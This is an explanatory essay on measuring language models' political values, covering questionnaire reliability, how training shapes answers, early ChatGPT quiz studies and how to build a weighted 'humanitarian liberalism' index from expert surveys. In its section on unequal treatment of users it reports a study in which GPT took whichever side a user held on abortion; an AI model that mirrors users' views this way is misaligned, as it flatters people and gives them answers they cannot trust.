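# Measuring the political values of AI systems with indices built from expert surveys

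## Basic terms for measuring a language model's political values

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. To measure a model's political values, researchers give it a political or ethical questionnaire like those pollsters give to people, record the answers, and combine them into a score on an index. The index may be broad, such as "left–right", or narrower, such as "humanitarian liberalism", which means concern for the welfare of all people combined with support for individual liberty and equal rights. Some indices are built from expert surveys, in which people chosen for their knowledge rate parties or countries, judge the questions, or give their own views. Researchers then compare the model's score with the experts' answers.

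These scores attract interest mostly because so many people use the systems. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, reports that hundreds of millions of people get answers to political questions from them. It is less clear whether the answers change anyone's views. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, ran a randomized experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. The voters shifted towards the model's position by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but the effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. They detected no effect without that instruction.

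### From one reply to a label

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT the statement "The right of recognized refugees on family reunification should be abolished" and allowed it to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". ChatGPT answered "disagree". The statement comes from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties. The label "liberal" follows from this answer only if many assumptions hold.

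A measurement has to give a similar result when it is repeated. When Hartmann and colleagues repeated all 38 German statements in the same order, some of ChatGPT's replies changed and its agreement with the Greens fell from 72.4 to 65.8 percent, but the Greens still came first. Changes to the procedure can matter more. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shift a model's measured position.

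The answer also has to reflect a view about refugees. "Disagree" is the liberal answer here, but a model could also give it because it tends to reject any change to the law. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and xAI's Grok voted no on 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones. Such a model would seem principled on a questionnaire full of statements that something "should be abolished", because disagreeing with them also means rejecting change.

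A single answer justifies calling a model "liberal" only if it represents the model's answers on other issues and in other settings. Aldahoul and colleagues found that one model can be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. In Barmettler's comparison of eight models, a model's position on a Swiss voter questionnaire did not predict the direction of its referendum votes, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate link. The word "liberal" also has different meanings in different countries. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter questionnaire, ChatGPT agreed with Germany's Liberals, a free-market party, exactly as often as with the Conservatives (55.3 percent of the time), so it is "liberal" only in the American sense.

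### How a language model produces an answer

Much of this fragility goes back to the way a model generates text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

Here f is the network and θ is its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

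Training has two phases. In the first, pre-training, the developer adjusts θ so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across a huge body of books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Timoneda's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The pre-training text contains arguments for and against family reunification, and a base model can continue either.

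Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on examples of instructions paired with good responses; about a thousand can be enough. The developer then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model generates several answers to the same prompt, typically four to nine, and human annotators rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers now use another AI system to supply part of the feedback.

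This phase unavoidably involves political choices, because someone has to decide what a good answer to a political question looks like. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for responses that fit certain traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A "neutral" reply to the refugee statement may therefore be as much a product of training as a "disagree" reply.

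The finished product that users interact with has more layers around the model. Developers add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes every conversation, and sometimes filters that block a request or change a reply. Timoneda distinguishes "model" from "assistant" because an outsider who sees only the reply usually cannot tell which layer produced it. The rest of the prompt also affects the reply, including any role the researcher assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single underlying ideology that a test could estimate. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly describes expressed values as the joint result of parameters, prompt and step-by-step reasoning.

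The last step is sampling, in which the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Suppose a model gives "disagree" a probability of 70 percent, "neutral" 20 percent and "agree" 10 percent. Ten runs will produce about seven "disagree" answers, and a researcher who asks only once has a 30 percent chance of recording a different answer. A setting called temperature, T, makes the probabilities more or less even by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. At T = 0.5, they become roughly 91, 7 and 2 percent. At T = 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

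Many studies set the temperature to zero to get repeatable results. This mostly works, and Aldahoul and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between repeated runs. But it hides how strongly a model favors an answer, because a model that splits 51 to 49 between two answers produces the same record as one that splits 99 to 1.

### Survey terms

Most of the terms survey researchers use for these problems also apply to language models. An *item* is one question or statement in a questionnaire, such as the one on family reunification. An *agree–disagree scale* is an ordered set of answers that the researcher numbers, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The researcher has to reverse the numbers for the refugee item because disagreement is the liberal answer.

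A *construct* is an attribute that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as humanitarian liberalism or anxiety. They infer it from answers to questions. An *index* is a single number calculated by a fixed rule from the answers to several items, such as the average score on items about refugees, foreign aid and equal rights.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. An index that gives the same model 70 in the morning and 50 in the afternoon has low reliability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. An index of humanitarian liberalism that actually measures a tendency to vote no lacks construct validity, even if its scores are consistent.

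Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into stages. Researchers start with a broad concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument to fit that definition, and apply the instrument to get measurements. Keeping the stages separate lets people argue about the definition without arguing about the questions. Someone may accept the definition of humanitarian liberalism but think the refugee item tests it poorly, or accept the item but think the definition is too narrow.

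Wallach and colleagues also insist that an instrument is valid only in a particular context, so researchers have to check its validity again in each new one. Decades of evidence that a questionnaire works on voters therefore do not establish that it works on a language model, which has no income, neighbours or vote. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models, reduce this problem by defining a construct as a systematic pattern in a model's responses, which implies nothing about a psychological state behind it. This narrower definition is sensible, but it leaves open whether the pattern in a model is the same one that the questionnaire measures in people.

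### Four separate claims

Public argument about "political bias in AI" tends to run together four claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a model's answers lean one way. Political scientists avoid calling this "bias", for reasons that Aldahoul and colleagues explain. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would have to be the gap between an answer and neutrality, and nobody has a definition of neutrality that can stand in for the truth. On family reunification, the neutral position might be existing law, the median voter's view, the middle of the scale, or silence. Political scientists instead speak of ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions. Scholars infer a legislator's ideology from votes in much the same way, without claiming to know what the legislator thinks. Researchers can still measure how far a model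 stands from the average voter, as long as they state that this is their reference point.

AI companies still use the term "bias". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines it through five behaviours: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and declining to engage without good reason. A questionnaire score provides some evidence about the third behaviour but very little about the others. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

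A different claim is that a model gets facts wrong. ChatGPT agreed with the Wahl-O-Mat statement that air traffic should be taxed more heavily, a question that no fact settles. Whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, by contrast, is a factual question. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) nevertheless codes "yes" to that question as liberal and "no" as conservative, so a model that reports the science correctly is scored as liberal. A reply can also be slanted through selection and emphasis even when every statement in it is correct, as OpenAI notes.

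Accuracy and political lean seem to interact in training. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that reward models trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness tended to lean left. Detecting this effect requires measuring accuracy and lean separately.

Unequal treatment of users is a separate issue. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took whichever side the user was on. Such a system could look centrist on average while giving almost no one a centrist answer. Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost no other users.

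Another test of equal treatment, from Anthropic, uses 1,350 pairs of requests for help written from opposing political perspectives. One of Anthropic's own models graded the responses, and the share of pairs it judged even-handed ranged from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model could get a perfect score on this test and still give left-wing answers to every item in a questionnaire.

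The most ambitious claim is that a model holds values. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) describes the dispute over this claim. Some researchers see a language model as a generator of many possible characters with no stable underlying identity. Others, including Mazeika and colleagues (2025), argue that large models have coherent preferences, which emerge as the models grow.

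Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that a model which really prefers A to B should still prefer A when A improves. They wrote graded versions of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with fixed alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the right order throughout in 41 percent of the comparisons with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in 59 percent with it on. The test is harsh, since one small dip counts as a failure, but these figures are low for anything that deserves to be called a preference. A questionnaire score can accurately measure a model's lean without showing that the model really prefers one thing to another.

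### History: the first tests, 2022–2023

The practice of giving political quizzes to ChatGPT began within days of its release on November 30, 2022. According to UnHerd (2022), the researcher David Rozado first posted on the subject on December 5. Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* reports that in his experiment four popular political quizzes all classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning, although it answered that it was neutral when asked directly about its politics. In January 2023, Hartmann and colleagues followed with a more careful study, whose design they had registered in advance. They used 38 statements from the German Wahl-O-Mat, 30 from its Dutch counterpart and 62 from the Political Compass, an online quiz with an economic and a social axis. They also repeated the German and Compass sets while varying the order, tone, negation and language. ChatGPT's answers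 were closest to the Greens in both countries and fell on the libertarian left of the Compass.

These quizzes placed a model on a scale that the quiz's makers had drawn. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with actual people. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, and read off the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared that distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. For a question with N ordered options, the agreement score is

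1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67 and one that always picks the fourth scores 0. Averaged over questions, most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

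Post-training lowered the match with both conservatives and liberals, but more with conservatives. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals, while text-davinci-003, a later model with post-training, scored 0.683 and 0.721. The later model was generally liberal but gave conservative answers on religion. Santurkar and colleagues wrote of "LM opinions" only for brevity, and said in a footnote that they took the opinions to be those of the people who had shaped the models. They did not treat a higher score as better, because a model that matched the public exactly would also match its prejudices.

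## What humanitarian liberalism means and how it differs from similar concepts

The humanitarian part of humanitarian liberalism extends concern for people's welfare to foreigners and criminals. In politics, this means support for foreign aid, refugees and humane punishment. The liberal part covers equal rights, free expression, religious freedom, freedom in private conduct such as sexual relationships, and due process, the rule that the state may punish people only after a fair procedure.

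Even within American English, "liberalism" has several meanings. Saucier (2013), in *Isms Dimensions*, counted at least four dictionary definitions, which refer to things as different as civil liberties, the free market and the gold standard. Only the meaning concerned with civil and political liberties is relevant here.

No published index appears to be called "humanitarian liberalism". The name describes a position, and the six-item index used as an example in later sections is only an illustration. A few existing questionnaires do combine similar material. IDRlabs' *Burnham Liberalism Test*, an online quiz, has 39 questions on civil liberties, equality, welfare and international cooperation. It goes back to a 1964 book by James Burnham, a critic who listed what he thought liberals believed, which is a poor basis for measurement. *Humanism and Normativism facet scales and short scales*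 (Nilsson, 2015) is a better precedent. One of its eight-item scales, on "well-being and rights", includes the claims that governments exist to promote people's welfare and that society exists to protect their rights, freedoms and dignity, but none of the eight items mentions foreign aid or refugees.

Someone who fully holds the position and someone who fully rejects it would answer roughly like this:

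| Issue | High scorer | Low scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | Rich countries should help poor ones, even at some cost | A government should spend its money on its own citizens |
| Refugees | A country should admit people who flee persecution | A country may turn them away |
| Punishment | Prisons should treat inmates decently | Criminals deserve harsh treatment |
| Free expression | People may say things that offend others or the government | The state may silence views it considers harmful |
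| Private conduct | Relationships between consenting adults are their own affair | The law should enforce moral standards |
| Religious freedom | Anyone may practise, change or abandon a religion | The state may suppress some religions |
| Due process | Even a terrorism suspect has a right to a fair trial | The police may lock up dangerous people without one |

Few people would give every answer in one column. A low score is also weak evidence of what a person believes instead, since a fascist and a revolutionary communist could both get one.

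### Related measures

The most familiar alternative is left–right placement. In the *Belgium Questionnaire 2014*, experts on Belgian politics placed each party's overall ideology on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Such placements usually depend heavily on economics, which humanitarian liberalism leaves out. A free-market party at 7 that welcomes refugees and defends civil liberties could therefore be far more humanitarian-liberal than a party at 1 that wants to nationalize industry and jail its critics.

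The Progressive Values Scale distinguishes progressives from traditional liberals within the left. To develop it, Proulx, Costin and colleagues (2022, *The Progressive Values Scale*) wrote 78 statements that they expected to divide the two groups, and tested them on 182 left-wing Americans. After a second study they kept 14 statements, which measure four things: support for mandated diversity, objections to cultural appropriation, willingness to shame people publicly for discriminatory views, and reliance on existing institutions, which lowers the score. The scale does not cover foreign aid, refugees or religious freedom. A traditional liberal who trusts courts and parliaments could agree with everything in the left-hand column of the table above and still score low. A conservative's score would also be hard to interpret, because the scale was developed only on left-wing respondents.

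Several psychological scales measure something close to the humanitarian part of humanitarian liberalism. *In search of the super-humane (those who identify with all of humanity)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes one by the psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues. It has nine questions, which people answer separately for their community, their country and all humans everywhere. High scorers care more about human rights, know more about humanitarian issues and are more willing to give to international charities. But the scale measures attachment to people and contains nothing about liberty, so a benevolent despot could score highly. Some of the wording also makes little sense for a language model. For example, one question, which *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* reproduces, is how often the respondent uses the word "we" for people in "my community".

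"Universalism", a value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, is broader than humanitarian liberalism. Jarrett quotes a definition that includes tolerance and "protection for the welfare of all people and for all nature", so caring strongly about wildlife can raise a person's score. Universalism is also more abstract. According to *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), people taking the Schwartz Value Survey rate the importance of 57 values. Someone can rate equality very highly without accepting any particular policy on refugees. Schwartz puts personal freedom under a separate value, self-direction.

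Moral Foundations Theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, traces moral judgment to a handful of basic intuitions. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes care as sensitivity to suffering, and fairness as rewarding fair behaviour, punishing cheating and upholding cooperation. The theory's questionnaire asks people to rate how relevant these considerations are to their moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that liberals value care and fairness more strongly, while conservatives give more equal weight to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A person who values care highly may still feel it only for compatriots and be indifferent to foreigners. Valuing fairness can even make a person less supportive of humane punishment, because fairness includes the urge to punish cheats.

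Other measures are closer to the liberal part. The World Values Survey, conducted in dozens of countries, yields a scale from "survival" to "self-expression" values. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and of gays and lesbians, and a say in economic and political life as concerns at the self-expression end. The survival end stresses economic and physical security, so someone who is poor or lives amid violence may score low without objecting to anybody's rights. Some of the survey's questions also concern approval rather than the law. One that appears in *EthosGPT* (2025) is how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 to 10. A person who considers it wrong but would never want the state to punish it looks illiberal on this question, even though they would give a liberal answer to one about the law.

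The closest match is probably the *Public Attitudes Towards the Liberal Script (PALS) Master Questionnaire* from SCRIPTS, a research cluster in Berlin that uses "script" to mean a set of ideas about how to organize a society. Respondents say whether every human should have the same basic rights in all countries, whether the government must always obey the courts, and whether their own country may reject refugees who face persecution at home. But the questionnaire has no question on foreign aid, and it also covers private ownership, business competition and the authority of science, on which a humanitarian liberal could take either side.

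### Cases where the parts conflict

The definition is clear only when concern for welfare and respect for liberty support the same answer. They may conflict over armed humanitarian intervention. Foreign troops might stop a government from massacring its own people, but they will also kill people and override that country's right to govern itself. Gerhards, Antoine and Ollroge (2022), in *The Liberal Script on Military Humanitarian Intervention*, analyzed the answers of almost 33,000 people in 24 countries. They found that 56 percent would let the international community use force when a country massively violates human rights. Belief in universal rights barely predicted the answer, with one extra point on a six-point scale associated with only 0.03 extra points of support for intervention. Gerhards and colleagues suspected that the question mixes commitment to human rights with aversion to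 force, and that these cancel out in some people. If so, an index of humanitarian liberalism should not give credit for either answer. The same survey includes a question about economic sanctions, which avoids the issue of military force, though sanctions can also hurt civilians.

A ban on hateful speech restricts expression in order to protect people from harm. Proulx and colleagues describe progressives as favoring limits on speech that could cause psychological harm, and traditional liberals as defending the freedom to express ideas. In a 2018 American survey that they cite, about 70 percent of "traditional liberals" agreed that political correctness was a problem, while 70 percent of "progressive activists" disagreed. Both groups put a lot of weight on equality and preventing harm. An index designer therefore has to decide in advance how to score support for a ban. The most natural rule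 is to lower the score on the liberal part and leave the humanitarian score unchanged, since both sides can claim to be protecting vulnerable people. Public shaming needs different treatment because it is a use of free speech, so someone who favors shaming but opposes bans should lose nothing on the liberal part.

Compulsory public health measures bring the welfare and liberty parts of humanitarian liberalism into conflict more directly. One SCRIPTS item is the statement that fighting the Covid-19 pandemic was more important than upholding all citizens' rights, such as free movement. If agreeing adds a point for welfare and subtracts one for liberty, the item contributes nothing to a combined index.

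SCRIPTS tests other trade-offs with a cleverer design. Some respondents read that the government plans to monitor everyone's medical records to reduce cancer deaths, and others read that it will only collect more data on cancer patients. The survey also varies at random whether respondents are told that experts expect the measure to help "slightly" or "strongly". Researchers can then compare the groups to estimate how much privacy people would give up for a given benefit.

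People differ widely on such trade-offs. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), four computer science students rated how far they endorsed limits on rights in 20 scenarios. Any two students chose the same point on a five-point scale 21 percent of the time and came within one point of each other 60 percent of the time. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but students answering at random would have reached 20 and 52 percent. Four students are a tiny sample, but the result is some evidence that the "humanitarian liberal" answer to such questions is not obvious.

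Some people are also hard to classify. A libertarian may oppose all government aid to poor countries because taxes fund it, yet give generously to charity. Judged by an item about government aid, this person would seem indifferent to foreigners. An item about whether people in rich countries have a duty to help would be better, because it separates concern for strangers from opinions about the state. A libertarian who rejects that duty as well should get a low humanitarian score and a very high liberal one.

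A religious relief worker may have spent years in refugee camps and also oppose abortion. Jarrett reports that members of Church World Service, a Christian relief organization, score particularly high on identification with all humanity. SCRIPTS, however, lists legal abortion among the things people may need to live freely, so opposition to it looks illiberal. The relief worker would reply that a fetus is a human being whose welfare counts, which makes the same opinion humanitarian. No index can settle that dispute, so it is better to leave abortion out and to test views on private conduct with issues that involve only consenting adults. The humanitarian movement of the nineteenth century also combined compassion with restriction, campaigning against both slavery and alcohol.

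### One index or two

The argument for a single index is that the two parts go together in many people. In surveys of several Western democracies, the economists Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann found that policy views cluster similarly in each country, with support for foreign aid in the left-wing cluster. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* cites research in which people who identify with humankind are more committed to human rights and less prone to right-wing authoritarianism. Nilsson's items on welfare and on rights correlate well enough to form one scale. If this pattern is general, a single number loses little information and is much easier to use.

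Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nilsson's statements are so easy to agree with that his sample of 491 American students gave each of the eight an average rating above 5 out of 7. People who endorse every principle in the abstract may still disagree when those principles conflict. The clusters that Enke and colleagues describe are also Western, and they concern left and right more than liberty.

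Other findings point to separate dimensions. Nilsson measured humanism and its supposed opposite, "normativism", which makes human worth depend on conformity and achievement. Support for well-being and rights was not negatively related to support for law and order, a scale that includes severe punishment. Many people evidently want the state both to protect everyone's dignity and to impose harsh sentences. Humane punishment may therefore be separate from the other values even within the humanitarian part of humanitarian liberalism.

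Saucier surveyed 703 adults in Oregon about a wide range of beliefs and found that aversion to inequality formed its own dimension, separate from one that combines trust in reason and common institutions with a belief in human goodness and freedom. Proulx and colleagues found that left-wing respondents who were more concerned about harm and equality tended to have higher progressive scores, even though willingness to shame people for their opinions also raises those scores. Within the left, then, stronger humanitarian concern may go with less tolerance for offensive speech.

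Gerhards and colleagues report a correlation of only .07, on a scale from −1 to 1, between belief in universal rights and "postmaterialism". Postmaterialists give free speech and a say in government priority over order and stable prices. Gerhards and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign that the two concepts are distinct. It may partly reflect crude measurement, since they measured belief in universal rights with a single question and postmaterialism with a three-way classification.

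Separate dimensions do not settle the question by themselves, because almost any scale splits if researchers look closely enough. According to *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity*, even the items that measure identification with all humanity repeatedly fall into two groups, one about feeling a bond with humanity and one about wanting to help. It is more useful to ask whether a total score hides something that matters.

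*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* gives an example of a total score that hides stronger, opposite correlations in its parts. The paper's scale of utilitarian thinking has one part on impartial concern for everyone's welfare and another on willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Identification with all humanity correlated at .33 with impartial concern and at −.19 with willingness to harm, but at only .13 with the total.

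The same could easily happen with humanitarian liberalism. Suppose that each part runs from 0 to 100 and the index is their average. A libertarian with 20 on the humanitarian part and 90 on the liberal part gets 55. So does an authoritarian philanthropist with 90 and 20, and so does someone who is lukewarm about everything. How much the average conceals depends on r, the correlation between the two parts. If both parts vary equally across respondents, the average captures this share of the total variation:

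(1 + r) / 2

At r = 0.8, the share is 90 percent, so a single index loses little information. The share falls to 65 percent at r = 0.3 and to 50 percent if the parts are uncorrelated.

Measurement error complicates the estimate of r because it pulls correlations towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of part 1 × reliability of part 2)

*The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* reports reliabilities of .71 for the "bond" items and .78 for the "concern" items. Two scales with these reliabilities would correlate at only about .74 even if they measured exactly the same thing. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence that bond and concern are separate constructs, unless researchers correct it for measurement error.

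To settle the question, researchers would have to give a full set of items to a large sample that includes many libertarians and religious conservatives, then test whether two underlying factors explain the answers clearly better than one. They should also check whether the separate scores predict behaviour that the average does not, such as donations to foreign charities or willingness to let opponents speak. For language models, they would have to repeat the study with models as respondents. That will be difficult because a few developers produce most of the leading models, and models with similar training are not independent data points.

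Until someone collects such data, publishing both scores is safer. Readers who want a single number can average them, but they couldn't recover the two scores from the average alone.

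## How an index is built from expert surveys

Experts can rate parties or countries for an index of humanitarian liberalism, judge which items belong in the index, and answer the items themselves. These tasks require different knowledge. For example, someone who knows where every Hungarian party stands on refugees has no special authority on whether Hungary should admit them.

### Rating, screening and answering

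The longest-running survey in which experts rate European parties is the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In the latest round, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, 2025). They rated the position of each party's leadership, regardless of their own opinion of it. One of the scales, GAL–TAN, comes close to the liberal part of humanitarian liberalism. It runs from "green, alternative, libertarian" at 0 to "traditional, authoritarian, nationalist" at 10. In the survey's wording, libertarian parties favor more personal freedom on matters such as abortion, divorce and same-sex marriage, while traditional parties want the government to be a firm moral authority (reproduced in Jolly, Bakker and colleagues, *Chapel Hill Expert Survey trend file, 1999-2019*, 2022). The expert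 has to cover all of this with one number, which is awkward for a party that accepts divorce and opposes abortion.

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, has collected ratings of countries from more than 5,000 experts (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026). The project tries to find at least five experts for each country and topic, of whom three should be citizens or permanent residents, and it excludes people with close ties to a party or government. One of its products covers much of the liberal part of humanitarian liberalism. Our World in Data's *Human rights index* (2025) republishes it as a score from 0 to 1 that averages freedom from violence by the state, political liberties and private liberties. The index measures what governments do rather than anyone's attitudes, and the two can differ, as when a government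 tortures prisoners while most of its citizens object.

Expert ratings of parties and countries are useful to an index of attitudes mainly as reference points. If experts consider one party much more humanitarian-liberal than another, its politicians should also score higher on the index, and the designer has a problem if they don't. Reference points also make scores easier to interpret, because "about the same as the average Dutch Green" is more informative than "76 out of 100".

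Experts who screen items do something else. The designer gives them the definition of the construct and a list of draft items, and asks whether each item is essential to it. A common summary is the content validity ratio:

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of judges and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 0.8 if nine out of ten judges call it essential, and 0 if they split evenly. The judges may also say how much each item should count. Screening therefore affects which items the index includes and sometimes how they are weighted, but it does not produce anyone's score.

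The remaining job for experts is to give their own views, as philosophers and economists do in surveys of their professions. Their average answer could serve as a reference point for a model's score, but it describes only what the panel thinks, not whether others should defer to it.

*Assessing the Measurement of Policy Positions in Expert Surveys* (Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin, 2015) points out that researchers who ask for party ratings usually want to learn about the parties rather than the population of experts, and that one very knowledgeable expert may be worth more than several poorly informed ones. When experts give their own opinions, researchers do want to learn about the population of experts, so it matters a great deal who replies. In the 2019 Chapel Hill round, 421 of the 1,803 experts contacted (23 percent) completed the survey. That response rate does limited harm to party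 ratings if the people who replied know the parties, but it could badly distort an average of personal opinions if people with strong views were keener to answer. V-Dem's rule against recruiting spokespeople for an ideology doesn't suit a survey of personal opinions, because it would remove some of the opinions that the survey is supposed to count.

### From a pool of items to a score

A designer starts by writing more items than the index needs, with several for each issue in the definition. The choice of advisers affects which items are suggested. Human rights lawyers, for example, will probably suggest many items about trials and few about foreign aid. Difficulty of measurement also limits the pool. Coppedge and colleagues identified seven principles of democracy in the literature but found two of them, majority rule and consensus, impossible to measure fully in a defensible way. V-Dem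 publishes full indices for the other five.

Screening then removes items on which the judges disagree. An item on abortion, for example, would probably be removed because the issue is so disputed. The result depends on who the judges are. An all-progressive panel might call a ban on hate speech essential to the humanitarian part, while a panel of libertarians would reject the item.

Suppose that six items survive, with answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). These items, and all the numbers attached to them, are invented:

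| Item | Weight | Expert average, 1–5 | Rescaled, 0–1 | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid: "Rich countries should help poor ones, even at some cost to themselves" | 1 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Refugees: "A country should be free to turn away people fleeing persecution" (reversed) | 1 | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Humane prisons: "Prisons should treat all inmates decently, whatever their crimes" | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
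| Free speech: "The state should ban views that many people find offensive" (reversed) | 1 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Private conduct: "Relationships between consenting adults are no business of the law" | 1 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Due process: "The police should be able to lock up terrorism suspects without trial" (reversed) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Total | 5 | | | 3.80 |

The next step is to decide which answer to each item scores high. Disagreement is the humanitarian-liberal answer to three of the items. The directions are mixed deliberately, so that a respondent who habitually says no, as Grok did in the Swiss referenda, doesn't get a high score for that reason alone. Strongly disagreeing with everything scores 50 out of 100, as does strongly agreeing with everything. Each half of the index is less balanced, since agreeing with everything scores 60 on the humanitarian items and 40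 on the liberal ones.

The weights are a judgment about how much each item should matter. Prisons and due process both concern the treatment of suspects and criminals, and at full weight they would make up a third of the index. Giving each half weight reduces their combined share to a fifth. A criminologist might well object, and there is no neutral way to settle the disagreement. Equal weights are also a judgment, because an issue's influence would then depend on how many items cover it.

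Rescaling puts every item on a range from 0 to 1:

x = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

For a reversed item, the score is 1 − x. The experts' average of 2.2 on the refugee item becomes (2.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.30 and, after reversal, 0.70. V-Dem instead rescales many of its component scores with the cumulative normal distribution. A component near the average of the data gets about 0.5, and one a standard deviation higher gets about 0.84. A score rescaled this way depends on other countries' scores, whereas the 0.70 on the refugee item depends only on the answer options.

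The last step combines the items, here with a weighted mean:

Index = 100 × Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ) / Σwᵢ

In this formula, wᵢ is the weight of item i and xᵢ is its rescaled score. The experts score 100 × 3.80 / 5 = 76. The three humanitarian items (aid, refugees and prisons) together contribute 1.90 out of a possible 2.50, which is also a score of 76, and the three liberal items contribute the same amount.

### How much the choices matter

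With equal weights, the experts' index would be 77. Doubling the weight of free speech, their lowest-scoring item, would reduce it to 73. Any set of weights would give an index between 60 and 90, their lowest and highest item scores.

The choice of items can matter more. Without the free speech item, the index is 80 and the liberal half is 87. Without the private conduct item, they are 72.5 and 67. The six items also leave out religious freedom, which is part of the definition. If the experts scored 0.95 on a fully weighted religious freedom item, their index would rise to 79. Clerical mistakes are at least as damaging as any of these decisions. A researcher who forgot to reverse the refugee item would report an index of 68.

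Changing the weights has little effect on the experts' score because they give similar answers to all six items. It affects respondents with uneven views much more. The libertarian from earlier scores 20 on the humanitarian half and 90 on the liberal half, for an index of 55. If the designer doubles the weight of every liberal item, the libertarian rises to 67 while the experts stay at 76. The gap between them shrinks from 21 points to 9 without any change in their answers. A designer could use this to make a particular model look close to the experts, which is a good reason to publish the weights before collecting the model's answers.

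A weighted mean also lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the parts prevents this, since a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is a compromise with five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, suffrage, and freedom of expression. Half of the index is their weighted mean and half is their product:

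Index = ½ × (weighted mean of the five) + ½ × (product of the five)

In the weighted mean, elected officials and suffrage each count for one eighth, and the other components for one quarter each. Coppedge and colleagues find good arguments for both multiplying the components and averaging them. The right to vote means little if the opposition cannot run, which favors multiplying. The argument for averaging is that restricted suffrage is less bad where excluded people can still organize and protest, as in Switzerland before 1971, than where they cannot, as in Mussolini's Italy. They had no strong reason to prefer either approach, so they gave both equal weight.

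Applying the same compromise to the two halves of the six-item index would lower the libertarian's score from 55 to about 37. Someone who scores 55 on both halves would fall only to 43, so the two would no longer get the same score. This arguably fits the definition better, since the definition requires both parts. But the experts' score would also fall, from 76 to 67, and 76 is already hard to interpret.

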